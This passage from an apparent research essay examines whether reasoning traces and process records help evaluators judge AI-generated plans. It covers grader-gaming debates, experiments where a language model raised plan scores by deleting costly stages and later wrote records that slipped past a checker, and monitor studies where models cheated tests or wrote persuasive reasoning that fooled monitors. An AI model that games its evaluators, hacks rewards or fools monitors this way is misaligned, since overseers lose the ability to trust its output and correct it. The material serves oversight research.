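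Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that considering only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe, because one still has to ask how it came up with them. For example, the generator that models its evaluator needs only about nine proposals, on average, to get a plan accepted, and that plan is nearly always one that fools the evaluator.

An outside evaluator can ask Foster's question about a generator's past record. Suppose it learns how ten earlier plans from the same method turned out. With the figures above, it should expect about six failures if the method picked the best of 10,000 plans, and most likely none if it submitted plans at random. Ten outcomes would be enough to tell these methods apart, even if the evaluator couldn't find the fault in any single plan. However, the evaluator would have to wait for the results, and the faults would have to show up when the plans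 were carried out.

Dai also pointed out that people already evaluate proposals from applicants who want a high rating. Effective altruism funders receive many grant applications, some possibly written to exploit the funders' weaknesses. The funders try to make their evaluation harder to fool, and nobody concludes that grant-making is doomed.

Turner replied that funders have to deal with whoever applies, whereas the designer of an AI system chooses what the system aims at. Because some people already seek money and status, it makes sense for funders to make their evaluation harder to game, but not for anyone to build a new applicant whose only aim is a high rating, especially one that may eventually understand the funders well enough to predict their every decision. This is a good reply for a developer, but it doesn't help a company that buys plans from a system someone else trained. Like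 the funders, that company has to make its evaluation harder to game, whatever the developer should have done.

Shah mainly disagreed about what the grader gets to see. A finished plan might be instructions to synthesise a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond. A grader with only these instructions may not know what the sequence is for, but the reasoning behind the plan would probably include the sequence's purpose. Shah identified this as the informed oversight problem and argued that a good grader should have all the reasoning that went into a plan, or even the model's entire training history.

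In an exchange with Foster about how to judge plans that are too complex to check, Shah also held that an evaluation can be accurate without predicting the plan's consequences. It would be enough for the evaluator to be justifiably confident that the AI had made the plan to achieve people's goals "in the normal way". On this view, information about a plan's origin can replace a full check of the plan, and tests for unusual internal computation are an attempt to provide that information.

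In his original argument, Turner had advised against repairs of this kind, such as adding more graders or relying on a very clever one, because the actor would still search for whatever errors remained. His follow-up, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022), describes his alternative, in which an agent's values guide its search for plans but are not what it tries to maximise. An agent that values learning and can reflect on its own thinking will avoid plans that merely trick it into expecting to learn, because it would learn less by following them. Its values therefore don't have to withstand every possible trick.

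Foster objected to Shah that an agent which aims at high scores still aims at them when someone can inspect its reasons. Safety then depends on an outside restraint that people have to maintain and that the agent does not aim to preserve. If developers understood a model's reasoning that well, he thought, they should use the knowledge to give the model better aims. Shah answered that people often don't know exactly what aims to give it, and may prefer a system that follows a process they approve of.

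Shah also argued that Turner's alternative needs a good evaluator too, but earlier, during training. Suppose the system puts a picture of diamonds in front of its camera and the developers, unaware of this, reward it. They may end up with a system that values pictures of diamonds. To avoid this, they would have to know how the system had produced what they were rewarding. Foster still considered an agent with direct aims more promising, but he agreed that this wasn't obvious.

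I take the disagreement to be about what to build more than about what evaluators should know.

Both sides accept that a plan from a system that aims at the score deserves less trust than a plan with the same score from a system that doesn't.

### A plan that scores higher with a step missing

An experiment with business plans shows how quickly a search guided by scores can find an evaluator's error. Manchuliantsau (2026), in *Win by Silence*, studied 26 plans for new ventures that a language model had written. Each plan is a chain of stages leading to a final goal of value V. Stage i has a cost c and a probability of success p, and a program works backwards from the goal to compute the score:

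R_i = −c_i + p_i × R_{i+1}, with R_n = V

A made-up plan to build a device, get it approved and launch it yields $100 million if all three steps succeed. Building costs $2 million and succeeds half the time, approval costs $10 million and succeeds 40% of the time, and the launch costs $20 million and succeeds 60% of the time. In millions of dollars, the plan is worth −20 + 0.6 × 100 = 40 from the launch onwards and −10 + 0.4 × 40 = 6 from approval onwards. The whole plan scores −2 + 0.5 × 6 = 1.

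Now someone deletes the approval stage and connects building directly to the launch. The score rises to −2 + 0.5 × 40 = 18. The venture still needs approval, but the plan no longer includes its cost or the risk of failing to get it. Manchuliantsau derives the general change from deleting stage k:

Δ_k = (product of p_i for all i < k) × [c_k + (1 − p_k) × R_{k+1}]

In the example this is 0.5 × (10 + 0.6 × 40) = 17. Deleting a stage can also lower the score. If the later stages lose enough money, a risky stage raises the score by making the venture less likely to reach them.

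The 26 plans had 57 stages that could be deleted under the study's rules, which protect the first and last stage of each plan. The formula gave the correct change in score for all 57. Deleting a stage raised the score in 27 cases and lowered it in 30, but every plan had at least one stage whose deletion raised its score. Manchuliantsau had predicted that five plans would have no such stage.

A language model then tried to improve each plan's score over five revisions. Its instructions allowed it to add, merge or remove stages, and the program recomputed all costs and probabilities, so the model couldn't write in better numbers. The instructions didn't mention that removing a stage could raise the score. For 21 of the 26 plans, the model found a higher-scoring version that included progress without accounting for the work behind it, usually by the first or second revision. Only one plan's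 score improved without such a gap.

The study's main check found a gap of this kind in 53 of the 54 revisions that raised a score, but it relies on records derived from model-written text. A separate measure, which counts only cases where the new chain skips a stage of the original, found 9 among the 54. The claim that the search found omissions is therefore well supported, but their frequency depends heavily on how an omission is defined.

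An AI judge that saw the whole plan and its background material did little better than the scoring program. It identified the missing stage in 23 of 26 plans with a deletion, but it also reported gaps in 25 of the 26 intact plans. When it compared the two versions of each plan, it chose the intact version as more complete all 26 times, but still chose the version with the deletion as the better plan all 26 times. Manchuliantsau used only one family of judges and one answer per question, and didn't compare judges that were told a plan came from a search with judges that weren't.

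Manchuliantsau's remedy is a program that withholds the score if a plan includes a change of state that no stage accounts for. It withheld the score for all 26 plans with a deletion and for none of the intact ones. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the program's records came from the plans themselves, so an intact plan was bound to match its own record in part. Manchuliantsau is developing a commercial version of the method.

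The program also changed the search. When the model received both the score and a list of unexplained changes, it found what the program counts as genuine improvements in 13 plans instead of one. After a refusal, its next revision closed the gap in 47 of 54 cases. But it still produced higher-scoring versions with gaps for 17 of the 26 plans, and ten revisions satisfied the program while skipping a stage. These results don't show that the revised plans would make better businesses, because the study has no data on how any venture turned out.

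In the last test, the model had information about how the program worked and could write the records that the program checked. It got past the check on its first revision for all six plans, which fits Turner's warning about rules against suspicious plans. Requiring stages to cite the source material didn't prevent this. Adding a minimum penalty for each claimed change, based on reference data, reduced the model's gains. With both measures in place, three of the six plans still outscored the honest version, down from all six. The penalty depends on how much progress a plan claims, so describing less of the work doesn't reduce it.

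## How much a record of the process can add in theory

Manchuliantsau's program looks for omissions in the text of a plan. Such a check can't detect a suspicious origin that leaves the text unchanged. For example, the natural solution to a programming exercise might be the same four lines of code whether a system works it out or copies it from the web. Suppose 30% of the solutions an evaluator receives are copies, and it has to identify them.

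If the evaluator sees only the code, it does best by calling every solution original, which is right 70% of the time. If it calls a random 30% of them copied, it is right only 58% of the time. A more capable evaluator would do no better, because it would also have no basis for treating identical texts differently. Its hit rate would equal its false-alarm rate, so d′ would be 0. With a log that reliably shows copying, the evaluator can reach 100% accuracy. If a third of the copies came from the system's memory and left no sign in the log, the best possible accuracy is 90%.

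If copied and original work differ slightly, the text contains some evidence of which it is. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected? (2023)* studies the similar problem of telling AI-written from human text, and proves that even the best detector gets worse as the two become more alike. It measures their difference by total variation distance, which is 0 if both sources are equally likely to produce any given text and 1 if they never produce the same text. A detector can score a random AI text above a random human text more than nine times in ten only if this distance is over 0.5.

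*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection (2023)* adds that any distance above 0 makes detection possible if the detector gets enough samples from the same source. Suppose an odd variable name appears in 60% of copied solutions and 50% of original ones, and that half of all systems always copy while the others never do. An evaluator can correctly tell whether a system copies 55% of the time from one solution, about 84% of the time from 100, and almost always from 1,000. But an evaluator that has to approve one plan has only one sample. In the earlier case, where 30% of solutions are copies, a solution with the odd name has a 34% chance of being one, so "original" is still the best guess and accuracy stays at 70%.

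### Questions that the output settles

If an ideal evaluator has a program's code, a record of the process can't help it tell whether the program cheats its tests. For example, a program meant to sort any list might instead return stored answers for the two lists in the tests. Anyone who fully understands the code can see this, however the system came to write it. The record helps only evaluators that can't work out everything that follows from the code.

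All real evaluators have such limits. In Christiano's oracle model, whether y is one of the worthless strings depends only on x and y, but in practice B can't tell without the list of A's queries.

Anwar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information. Shannon information, the standard measure, includes everything a reader with unlimited computing power could extract. Usable information includes only what a particular class of readers can extract. Computation can increase usable information by putting facts into a more convenient form. A limited monitor may therefore judge better from the trace than from the output, even though the output contains everything an ideal evaluator needs.

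### A limit on what the trace can add

In their mathematical model, X is the prompt, Z is the reasoning trace, O is the output, and Y is the property the evaluator wants to know about, such as whether the code cheats. The generator reads X, writes Z, and then uses both to write O. Y depends only on X and O.

Anwar and colleagues compare an ideal evaluator that has only the prompt with one that has the prompt and the trace. Neither has the output. If δ is the difference in their accuracy, then

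0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

Here I(Y; Z | X) is the conditional mutual information between the property and the trace. It measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the property, on average, for someone who already has the prompt. It is measured in nats, and a fair coin toss has 0.693 nats (one bit) of uncertainty. If the trace provides 0.02 nats, δ can be at most √0.04 = 0.2, so an evaluator that is right 70% of the time from the prompt alone can be right at most 90% of the time with the trace.

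δ can't be negative because an ideal evaluator can ignore the trace. The proof of the upper limit looks at how the trace changes the probabilities that the evaluator assigns to the possible values of Y. Accuracy can't rise by more than the total change in these probabilities, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits that total by the information gained.

This limit can be halved, because probabilities add up to one. If some rise, others fall by the same total amount, so no single probability can account for more than half of the total change. With 0.02 nats, the gain is therefore at most 0.1. A trace can reach this lower limit, since one that lets an ideal reader guess a fair coin toss correctly 60% of the time instead of 50% provides almost exactly 0.02 nats.

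A trace can also provide information without improving accuracy. The odd variable name provides about 0.004 nats of information about whether a solution is a copy. The original formula would allow an accuracy gain of 0.09 from this, but the actual gain is zero because the name never changes the best guess.

Anwar and colleagues also work out how much information a trace must provide for a given accuracy. If a yes-or-no property is equally likely to be true or false, 70% accuracy takes at least 0.119 bits, 90% takes at least 0.531 bits and 99% takes at least 0.919 bits. Going from 90% to 99% takes almost as much more information as going from 70% to 90%.

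### Why a relevant trace may not help

One might expect a trace to help the evaluator whenever the output depends on it. The following identity shows why this isn't so:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The left side is how much information the trace gives about the output. The right side splits this into information about the property and information about the rest of the output. If the trace gives no information about the output, both terms on the right are zero, so the trace must be linked to the output to give any information about the property. That link isn't sufficient, because all the information may be about the rest of the output.

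For example, suppose a system decides at random whether to write in Python or Java and, separately, whether to cheat. If its trace covers only the choice of language, the trace provides one bit of information about the output and none about cheating. Anwar and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which the trace describes a correct algorithm but not how the program will pass a large matrix from one step to the next. That later choice may determine whether the program crashes.

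The link also doesn't show that the generator needed its reasoning, because even a trace that merely contains parts of the answer is linked to the answer.

An ideal evaluator that sees the output always does at least as well as one that sees only the trace. Its advantage is large only if the trace leaves several outputs possible and they differ in the property being judged. Broad features of a plan are therefore easier to judge from a trace than details the generator decides while writing. Similarly, being able to read the model's internal computation as well as its trace helps an ideal evaluator only to the extent that the computation contains information about the property that the trace doesn't.

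### How real monitors fall short

An ideal reader of the trace does two things: it works out which outputs are likely to follow, and it judges whether those outputs have the property. Anwar and colleagues call errors in the prediction the information gap and errors in the judgement elicitation error. They prove that

loss of accuracy ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

If each error is 0.005 nats, the monitor's accuracy is at most 14 percentage points below that of an ideal reader of the same trace.

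Suppose the trace describes a program that will use a "lookup table", which is this generator's term for stored answers to the tests. A monitor that expects an ordinary lookup table predicts the wrong program, which is an information gap. It is elicitation error if another monitor predicts the program correctly but accepts it because the trace describes the stored answers as an optimisation.

A monitor can reduce its information gap by studying earlier traces from the same generator together with the outputs that followed. Reducing elicitation error requires a more capable monitor, more time to think or a better way of asking for the judgement. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to matter more for current models, which have little ability to hide their reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

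If a generator hides its reasoning, its best monitor may be another copy of the same model. The copy predicts what follows from the trace exactly as the generator does, so the information gap is zero. Stickland and Korbak found something like this in an experiment, where the best monitor for a model trained to write traces with hidden content was the model itself. However, the copy still has to judge what it predicts. It may have the same blind spots as the original, or it may not report the cheating it foresees, and both would count as elicitation error.

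### When the property is the origin itself

All these results rely on the assumption that Y depends only on the prompt and the output. Whether text was copied doesn't fit this assumption, because the same four lines may be copied or original. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not apply to properties of the process or the generator, such as whether the generator is aware of its situation.

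The proof of the limit still works for such properties if both evaluators have the output and only one has the record:

0 ≤ gain from the record ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X, O))

Here Z can be a log or a trace. For the program that cheats its tests, the right side is zero. For the copied solutions, a reliable log removes all the uncertainty, about 0.61 nats, which makes the right side greater than 1. The formula doesn't help in that case, because accuracy can't rise by more than 100 percentage points anyway. Calculating the gain directly gives 30 percentage points.

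A plan's quality can also depend on facts that appear in neither the brief nor the plan. The database plan from the first section works only if copying the data takes about nine hours, which depends on the database's size. If the system looked up the size and the reviewer doesn't know it, the record contains evidence about the plan's quality that even an ideal reader couldn't get from the text.

### Whether more information can do harm

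The same reasoning that keeps δ from being negative applies to evidence in general. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, defines one source of evidence as more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a decision-maker can achieve with it any expected losses achievable with the other. This is the case if one could produce the less informative source from the more informative one by discarding detail or adding random noise. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gives a general proof of the converse.

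A plan with its record is therefore at least as useful to an ideal evaluator as the plan alone. Similarly, a provider's summary made from a raw trace can't be more useful to such an evaluator than the trace.

Many sources can't be ranked this way. Suppose one check catches half of the bad plans and never rejects a good one, while another catches every bad plan but rejects half of the good ones. With 50 bad plans among 1,000, the lenient check lets 25 bad plans through and the strict check rejects 475 good ones. The strict check is better only if accepting a bad plan is more than 19 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order* (Chen, 2025) proposes two rankings that cover more pairs than Blackwell's and applies them to decisions with two options, such as accepting or rejecting.

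Blackwell's result assumes that the evaluator knows how often each kind of record accompanies good and bad plans, and that reading the record takes no effort. Real evaluators may misjudge what a record means, as the AI reviewers of restaurant recommendations did when a detailed account led them to raise more false alarms. They may also have trouble following a long record. Anwar and colleagues note that added material can make a trace harder for a limited monitor to interpret.

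Blackwell's theory also treats the evidence as fixed. But a generator may behave differently because someone will read the record, a problem economists have studied in people who work for others.

### Paying an agent for more than results

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asks when an employer should use extra information about what a worker did. In one of his examples, a repairman's effort makes a machine run longer before it breaks down. The employer can't observe the effort, only how long the machine runs, which also depends on luck. Paying by running time gives the repairman a reason to work hard, but it also makes his pay depend on luck, which he dislikes.

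Let x be the running time, a the repairman's effort and y an additional signal that both of them observe. The signal has no value if the probability of seeing x and y together has the form

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

This means that once the employer knows the running time, the signal reveals nothing more about effort. Otherwise, some contract that uses the signal can make both the employer and the repairman better off. For example, the machine may also fail because of a part the repairman can't control. Knowing which part failed is then valuable, and the best contract pays him more for the same running time if that part caused the failure.

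The result applies even to a very noisy signal, as long as using it costs nothing. Holmstrom doesn't say how much a signal is worth, and he warns that an informative one may be useless if the contract has to take a simple form. An employer could save money by looking for the extra information only after a bad outcome, or at random.

His mathematics also relies on the first-order approach, which checks only that no small change in effort would make the worker better off, instead of comparing every level of effort he could choose. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, examine the principle without this shortcut. They note that economists regard the principle as one of the few general results in the field.

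In AI training, the reward takes the place of the contract. The same test for a useful signal applies, so a log is worth using in the reward only if it reveals something about the generator's conduct that the result doesn't. A log can also clear the generator of blame, for instance by showing that a sound plan failed because of a power cut.

The repairman's dislike of risk applies less well to AI systems. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no benefit in monitoring a risk-neutral worker, one who cares only about average pay, and a system trained to maximise average reward resembles such a worker. But their result relies on the employer being able to measure the outcome and make the worker bear its full consequences. In Christiano's problem, the evaluator can't measure how good the output is, so a record may be valuable even if the generator is indifferent to risk.

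In Holmstrom's model, the worker can influence the signal only through his effort. A log kept by the surrounding software comes close to meeting this condition, but a reasoning trace doesn't, because the generator can write different reasoning for the same plan.

### When watching produces conformity

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) describes a situation in which an employer is better off not seeing what an expert does. Neither of them knows how able the expert is. The expert wants to appear able, and the employer can't tie the expert's pay to results.

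His numerical example can be applied to an engineer who has to say whether a database has a hidden fault. Half of all databases have one, and half of all engineers are able. An able engineer's tests always find a fault when there is one, but when there is none they are right only half the time. The other engineers' tests are right half the time whether or not there is a fault. The employer later learns whether the engineer was right.

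If the employer learns only whether the report was correct, the engineer's best strategy is to report what the tests show. A correct report raises the employer's estimate of the chance that the engineer is able from 50% to 60%, and a wrong one lowers it to 40%. Engineers who follow their tests are right five times in eight.

Now suppose the employer also sees what the engineer reported. If engineers still followed their tests, the employer would draw these conclusions:

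| Engineer's report | Database | Chance that the engineer is able |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Faulty | 67% |
| Fault | Sound | 50% |
| No fault | Faulty | 0% |
| No fault | Sound | 50% |

Reporting a fault is never worse for the engineer's reputation than reporting none, and is sometimes better, so an engineer whose tests find nothing would report a fault anyway. One possible result is that every engineer reports a fault. The reports are then right only half the time, and the employer can learn nothing about ability from them.

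The harm depends on how strongly one answer suggests ability. Prat shows that if able engineers correctly clear at least three-quarters of sound databases, honest reporting is again possible even when the employer sees the reports. The employer then gets equally good advice and learns more about who is able. The temptation to conform is strongest when the employer sees the reports but not the consequences, because an engineer who invents a fault cannot be found wrong.

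Even without career ambitions, an AI system can face a similar incentive if developers reward it for seeming competent or use an evaluator's impressions to choose which version to keep. In training experiments, Anwar and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that a monitor approved of, and some learned to write convincing reasoning while still cheating.

Other assumptions in Prat's model fit AI less well. Developers can commit to a reward rule before training starts, which gives them more control than Prat's employer has. Reading a model's record after training gives that model no new incentive, as long as nobody uses the evaluator's opinion to train or select later models. The model may still have learned during training to behave differently when it expects someone to read its record.

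Once the engineer has reported, seeing the report can only help the employer judge the engineer's ability, but beforehand the employer may do better by promising not to look. Prat concludes that information about an action should not come out before its consequences are visible, and notes that Swedish law gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government has implemented it. But an evaluator that has to approve a plan needs the record before the plan has had any consequences.

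## Experiments that show evaluators the reasoning or withhold it

Researchers can test whether a record of how outputs were produced helps an evaluator by having it judge the same outputs twice, once from the output alone and once with the generator's reasoning or a description of its work attached. Because the researchers know which outputs are bad, they can measure how the added text changes the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. In the experiments below, the evaluators are all AI models. Some detected several times as many bad outputs when shown the reasoning, while others approved bad answers they had rejected before reading it.

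### Detecting what influenced an answer

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, a 2025 paper by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, made this comparison well known. One model solved programming tasks and sometimes cheated to pass the tests, while a second model monitored it. The monitor caught much more of the cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning as well as its actions. Those models are now several generations old. A follow-up by Melody Guan and colleagues, *Monitoring Monitorability*, used a broad benchmark instead of a single setting.

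A more recent comparison, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026), studied small models that anyone can download. These models run the same layers several times before producing each piece of text, which lets them compute more without writing more. Each of the 865 questions came with a cue. In five tasks, the cue was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it was a relevant fact, such as the user's preference for a morning that runs on autopilot. A monitoring model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged whether the response showed that the model had relied on the cue. The monitor saw only the final answer, only the reasoning, or both.

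The table gives the monitor's scores, in percent, for a looped model called Ouro-2.6B-Thinking.

| Task | Final answer only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (cue is the answer) | 1 | 73 | 83 |
| Science (cue is the answer) | 5 | 66 | 65 |
| Health (cue is the answer) | 4 | 55 | 57 |
| Safety (cue is the answer) | 4 | 28 | 32 |
| Engineering (cue is the answer) | 14 | 56 | 61 |
| Legal judgement (cue is a fact) | 96 | 100 | 100 |
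| Knowledge (cue is a fact) | 80 | 99 | 100 |
| Preference (cue is a fact) | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 36 | 72 | 75 |

These scores adjust for correct answers the model would have given without the cue. Suppose it answers a question correctly in one of four attempts without the cue and in all four with it. At least three of the four correct answers are due to the cue. A monitor that flags at least three of the four scores 100%, and one that flags two scores 67%.

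In the first five tasks, the user's guess was right, so a model that copied it gave the same answer as a model that solved the problem. The monitor could therefore learn almost nothing from the final answer. In the other three tasks, the model usually explained in its answer how the supplied fact had led to its choice, so the monitor didn't need to see the reasoning.

That depends on the model continuing to explain its answers. Wang and colleagues had a smaller model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, run its layers eight times instead of four, and its final answers often became shorter. One shrank from 156 tokens (words or parts of words) to six, which gave only the chosen letter. On the preference task, the monitor's score from the final answer fell from 46% to 3%, while its score from the reasoning stayed at 100%.

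Reading the reasoning also helped with seven models other than the Ouro models, six of them without loops. Average scores for these models ranged from 29% to 64% from the final answer alone and from 66% to 81% from the reasoning alone. Adding the final answer to the reasoning lowered the average for most of the seven.

The score is seriously limited because it doesn't count false alarms. A monitor that flagged every response would get 100%. The monitor also checked for explicit reliance on the cue, so the experiment mainly measures how often the reasoning includes an acknowledgement of the cue's influence. It doesn't show that the monitor would detect a bad answer, and in five of the tasks the copied answers were correct.

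*Monitoring Monitorability* and the Ouro results also provide little evidence about the strongest current systems. OpenAI reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is substantially less monitorable through its reasoning than its earlier models. Wang and colleagues cite this finding as a reason for their study. Some observers have speculated that Astra uses loops. In the Ouro models, more loops made the reasoning less revealing on some tasks when the models were prompted for concealment, but the looped model in the seven-model comparison was no less monitorable than the others.

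How much an evaluator gains from seeing the reasoning also varies by generator. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, an evaluator who read only the final answers from Step-3.5-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B would have missed more than 90% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged a misleading hint, though cut-off outputs explain a little of this for Step-3.5-Flash. The answer mentioned the hint when the reasoning didn't in only 0.5% of cases, so an evaluator looking for such influences learns very little from the answer that it can't learn from the reasoning.

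### Reasoning that reverses a correct verdict

Reading the reasoning can also make a monitor miss a fault it would otherwise have caught. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to behave in ways that its later instructions would forbid. In one of five settings, they rewarded the model for recommending a smaller payoff now over a larger one later, then gave it a "constitution" of principles that favoured the larger payoff. In another, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, then told it to avoid harm.

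As training progressed, the models broke the principles more often and reinterpreted them to justify doing so. One model, told to seek the greatest long-term benefit, recommended the immediate payoff and suggested that the later one might not be needed in a year. Another argued that a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so raise awareness. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a term from psychology for reasoning that starts from a desired conclusion and looks for support.

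The monitor was a copy of Llama 3 8B without the extra training. It judged each response twice, once from the principles and the final answer and once with the reasoning added. Howe and Carroll counted the violations that the monitor flagged from the answer but approved after reading the reasoning. The count rose during training in all five settings. With a more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the reasoning reversed a correct verdict in at most two of about 60 cases, and the number didn't rise with training.

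The small monitor had flagged these violations without the reasoning, so the principles and the answer already contained what it needed. The experiment is therefore a clear case of harm from added information, but it doesn't show that the reasoning harmed the monitor on balance. The count leaves out violations the monitor caught only with the reasoning, as well as false alarms. The number of violations also grew during training, so the count could have risen even if the reasoning had misled the monitor on the same share of violations throughout.

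The set-up may also have encouraged rationalising. In four of the five settings, the prompt asked the model what it thought the right answer was before taking it through the principles. Without this step, motivated reasoning still usually increased, though less steadily. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once and give no error bars.

Companies often use small monitors because they are fast and cheap, and pass only the doubtful cases to a larger model. Howe and Carroll point out that this arrangement fails if the reasoning leads the small monitor to a confident but wrong judgment, because the case then never reaches the larger model. A company could instead have the small monitor judge each case with and without the reasoning, and pass on every disagreement. This would catch all the reversals that Howe and Carroll counted, because a reversal is by definition a disagreement between those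 two judgments. However, the small monitor would have to judge each case twice, and the larger model would have more cases to review.

### Reasoning that makes wrong answers look right

A monitor can be misled without any such training. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten AI judges mark answers to 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions collection. A small model, Qwen3-8B, had written the answers, and only 116 were correct. The judges saw either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning that led to it.

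One question asked who the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns" is. In its reasoning, the model put the song on the wrong album, settled on the name Amanda Kessel, wrote that it should make sure, and then repeated the name. The correct answer was Lisa Stelly, so the reasoning only adds confidence to a mistake. Another question asked when Toyota first came to the United States. The model answered 1958, but noted in its reasoning that some sources give 1957 for the first import. The correct answer was 1957, so in this case the reasoning gives a judge a good reason to doubt the model's answer.

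Tu and colleagues conclude that reasoning misleads weak judges and that strong judges can sometimes use it to find errors. They mainly measure how often a judge's verdict is correct, so I converted their figures to hit rates, false-alarm rates and d′. Each cell gives the value without the reasoning, then with it.

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Correct verdicts | d′ |
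|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% | 58% → 33% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% → 26% | 6% → 6% | 54% → 41% | 1.35 → 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 70% → 71% | 11% → 17% | 74% → 74% | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% | 63% → 76% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% | 76% → 84% | 1.88 → 1.59 |

The two judges whose verdicts improved, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rejected many more answers when they saw the reasoning, which helps when 77% of the answers are wrong. A judge that rejected every answer would have been slightly more accurate than DeepSeek-V3.1 was with the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more accurate than such a judge, but it rejected 51 of the 116 correct answers, up from 11 without the reasoning.

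The estimate of d′ fell for all ten judges. With so few correct answers, chance could explain the smaller drops, including those of the strong judges. But the figures provide no evidence that the strong judges got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They may have found real errors in some traces, as Tu and colleagues suggest, while becoming too strict about others.

On arithmetic problems, by contrast, overall accuracy overstated the benefit of showing the reasoning. Qwen3-8B judged answers to 500 school-level problems from a collection called GSM8K, and 94% of the answers were correct. With the reasoning, the share of its verdicts that were correct rose from 75% to 95%, because it accepted more answers and most of them were correct. But it also accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12 without the reasoning.

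The source of the reasoning also mattered. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, all the judges, including the strong ones, accepted more wrong answers after reading the reasoning. When Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts into some of the reasoning, nearly all the judges became more likely to reject answers. Replacing those facts with false statements increased that tendency further. The judges were therefore responding to both how smoothly the reasoning read and whether it was true.

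### Explanations of images

An explanation shouldn't help a judge much if the answer depends on a picture the judge can see. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested this with 14 models that can read text and images. The main set had 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that models tend to misdescribe. One of the judges, GPT-5.4 mini, had also written the answers, 84 correct and 96 incorrect. The judges saw the image, question and answer, either alone or with one of several kinds of explanation.

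- A reasoning trace that GPT-5.4 mini had written together with the answer.
- A plain justification that it wrote afterwards for the same answer.
- An argument written to persuade, using one of 41 techniques such as threats or dense information.
- A vacuous explanation that could accompany any answer.
- A reasoning trace taken from a different question in the same field.

The first three kinds of explanation had almost the same effect. Without an explanation, the average judge rejected 42% of the wrong answers. It rejected 29% when shown a reasoning trace and 30% when shown a plain justification or a persuasive argument. It also rejected fewer of the correct answers, between 12% and 13% instead of 23%. The average judge therefore accepted about 12 or 13 more wrong answers and nine or ten more right ones.

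The judges' overall accuracy fell only slightly, from about 58% to between 56% and 57%, because the extra right answers they accepted nearly offset the extra wrong ones. Cai and colleagues found no clear change in average d′. They count accepting a correct answer as a hit. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as the hit instead, the criterion rose by about 0.4, meaning the judges needed more evidence of a fault before they rejected an answer.

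When given a plausible explanation, judges accepted between 36% and 39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one. With the vacuous explanation, they accepted only 10% of such answers, so randomness in the judging and the presence of extra text account for a small part of the effect. Across all answers, vacuous explanations made the judges slightly stricter, and traces from other questions made them much stricter.

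Rhetoric added nothing to the effect of the explanations. Three models, two of them also judges in the experiment, rated how persuasive each technique sounded, and the ratings did not correlate with how many wrong answers the judges stopped rejecting. Removing emotional or manipulative language from explanations would therefore leave most of the problem in place. Cai and colleagues also tried warning the judges and having them answer the question themselves first, but these measures gave limited protection that varied from judge to judge.

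The eight open-weight judges accounted for most of the change. Their rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points. Four of the six proprietary judges had smaller drops. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when shown an explanation. GPT-5.6 Luna also rejected fewer correct answers, so the explanations made it better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. On a separate set of questions, however, it too accepted more wrong answers when they came with explanations.

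### Accounts that make evaluators reject good work

In Chen and colleagues' restaurant experiment, described earlier, more thorough accounts instead raised the false-alarm rate. The five evaluators differed widely, which the pooled figures don't show, and much of the effect depended on a small detail in how they saw the evidence.

Each of the 19 tasks gave the evaluator a user's requirements, several restaurants, excerpts from customer reviews and a recommendation. In one task, the user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The wrong recommendation was Chateau West, and one of the reviews complained about an $80 meal for two. In the unlabelled condition, the evaluator saw that this was a negative review about price but not which restaurant it was about. The only difference in the labelled condition was that the evaluator also saw the name Chateau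 West.

An evaluator without labels may be unable to verify a recommendation even when it is right. Suppose the assistant correctly recommends Le Sel and gives a detailed account claiming that Le Sel meets the price requirement. The evaluator can't confirm this from the reviews, because the complaint about the $80 meal might be about Le Sel.

The table shows how often each evaluator rejected correct recommendations, first with no account and then with the most thorough one.

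| Evaluator | Reviews without restaurant names | Reviews with restaurant names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | No clear rise |

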